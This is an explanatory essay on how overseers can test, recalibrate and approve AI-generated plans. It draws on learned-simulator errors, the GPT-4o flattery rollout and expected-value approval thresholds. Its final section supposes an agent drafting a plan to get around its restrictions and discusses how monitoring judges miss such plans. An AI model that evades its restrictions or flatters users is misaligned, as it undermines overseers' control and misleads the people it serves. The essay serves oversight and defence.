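A simulator can test plans for which nobody has written a complete set of rules, but a learned simulator makes its own mistakes. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot was trained to pick up a box in a learned simulator. In one run, the simulated box jumped into the robot's grasp when it moved its hand into a lifting pose. In another, the robot pulled the box towards itself from a distance, as if by an invisible force. The researchers tried these behaviours on the real robot and used the data to correct the simulator. *WoVR* (2026) reports that prediction errors accumulate over a simulated run, so a long plan is harder to test this way than a short one.

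A small real trial avoids this problem, as long as it tests the part of the plan that might fail. Before moving a piano, two friends could carry a cardboard box of the same dimensions up the stairs. They would learn whether the piano fits round the landing, but not whether they can lift it.

OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests looked good, but none measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results. Fully withdrawing the update took about 24 hours and couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

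When trials take little time and few resources, a model can choose what to try and the results can show whether it works, as in the research agent built by Foster and colleagues. A bad choice wastes a run, but a plan counts as a success only if its trial succeeds.

### Recalibrating on past outcomes

An overseer with records of earlier plans can use them to correct the judge's estimates. If plans the judge rated 77% likely to succeed have succeeded 22% of the time, the overseer should treat the next 77% rating as a 22% chance. This correction doesn't change how the judge ranks plans, but giving the judge the records can improve its ranking, as it did when Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 the results of past AI experiments.

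These corrections go out of date when the planner changes. On one set of proposals from late in training, Lin and colleagues' predictor ranked 61% of pairs correctly with updated records, but only 46% with the original ones. It also mattered which proposals they ran to update the records. When they ran the ones the predictor rated highest, the trained model's proposals brought an average gain of 17.1 on their measure, compared with 10.8 when they ran the same number chosen at random. The highest-rated proposals include the ones the predictor overrates most, so running them helps correct the mistakes that training would otherwise reinforce.

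An overseer who carries out only approved plans never learns which rejected plans would have worked. The overseer could find out by trying a few rejected plans where failure would do no harm.

### When to approve

Suppose a plan brings a gain of B if it works and a loss of C if it fails, and rejecting it brings neither. If the chance of success is *p*, approving the plan is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

on average. This is positive only if

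p > C / (B + C)

If the overseer gains 1 when an approved plan works and loses 1 when it fails, it should approve any plan with more than a 50% chance of working. In the coding study, Gemini 3 Pro estimated on average that its finished patches had a 77% chance of working. An overseer who trusted that average would approve the patches and expect to gain an average of 0.54 per patch (0.77 − 0.23). But only 22% of the patches worked, so approving them all would lose an average of 0.56 per patch (0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56).

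Recalibration would avoid that loss, but Gemini's estimates barely distinguished the patches that worked from those that failed, so nearly every corrected estimate would be close to 22%. The overseer would then reject almost every patch, including the ones that worked.

Testing a plan first can be better than approving or rejecting it outright. If the plan has probability *p* of working, *B* is the benefit if it works and *C* is the loss if it fails, then a trial that uses resources worth *k*, does no damage and shows for certain whether the plan works has an expected value of *pB* − *k*. This is better than rejecting the plan if *k* is less than *pB*, and better than approving it if *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*. For example, with a 22% chance of success and a benefit of 1, a trial that uses resources worth 0.1 has an expected value of 0.12.

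The larger the loss from failure, the more likely a plan must be to work before an overseer should approve it. If failure would lose 99 times as much as success would gain, the plan needs a 99% chance of working. It takes about 300 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that similar plans fail less than 1% of the time, and few overseers will have such a record. Reducing the loss is often easier. If a backup makes the loss equal to the gain, the plan needs only a 50% chance of working.

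### When the plan would do harm

In the cases discussed so far, wrongly accepting a plan has been the worse error. Wrongly rejecting a plan is worse when the question is whether a harmful plan could succeed. For example, an overseer may find that an agent has drafted a plan to get around its restrictions. If the judge wrongly rates that plan as unworkable, the overseer may not guard against it.

Let *q* be the chance that the plan would succeed without precautions, *H* the harm if it did, and *D* the cost of precautions that would stop it. The precautions are worthwhile if *q* is greater than *D*/*H*. If the harm is 100 and the precautions cost 1, the threshold is 1%. If the judge puts *q* at 0.5% when it is really 5%, the overseer skips the precautions, which saves 1 but leads to an average loss of 5.

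Correcting a judge's estimates for overconfidence can be dangerous, because it could push a workable harmful plan below the threshold. A rescaling based on ordinary coding tasks might turn an estimate of 77% into 22%, and instructions to look for flaws also tend to lower estimates. It is safer to ask the judge how someone might get round each obstacle, because one bad step doesn't make the goal unreachable and models often miss unusual solutions. Repeated attempts also matter, since a plan with a 5% chance of success per try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

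An overseer with several judges should treat a harmful plan as workable if any one of them rates it workable. This rule gives less protection when the judges tend to make the same errors. If two judges each miss 10% of workable plans, they would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but about 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.
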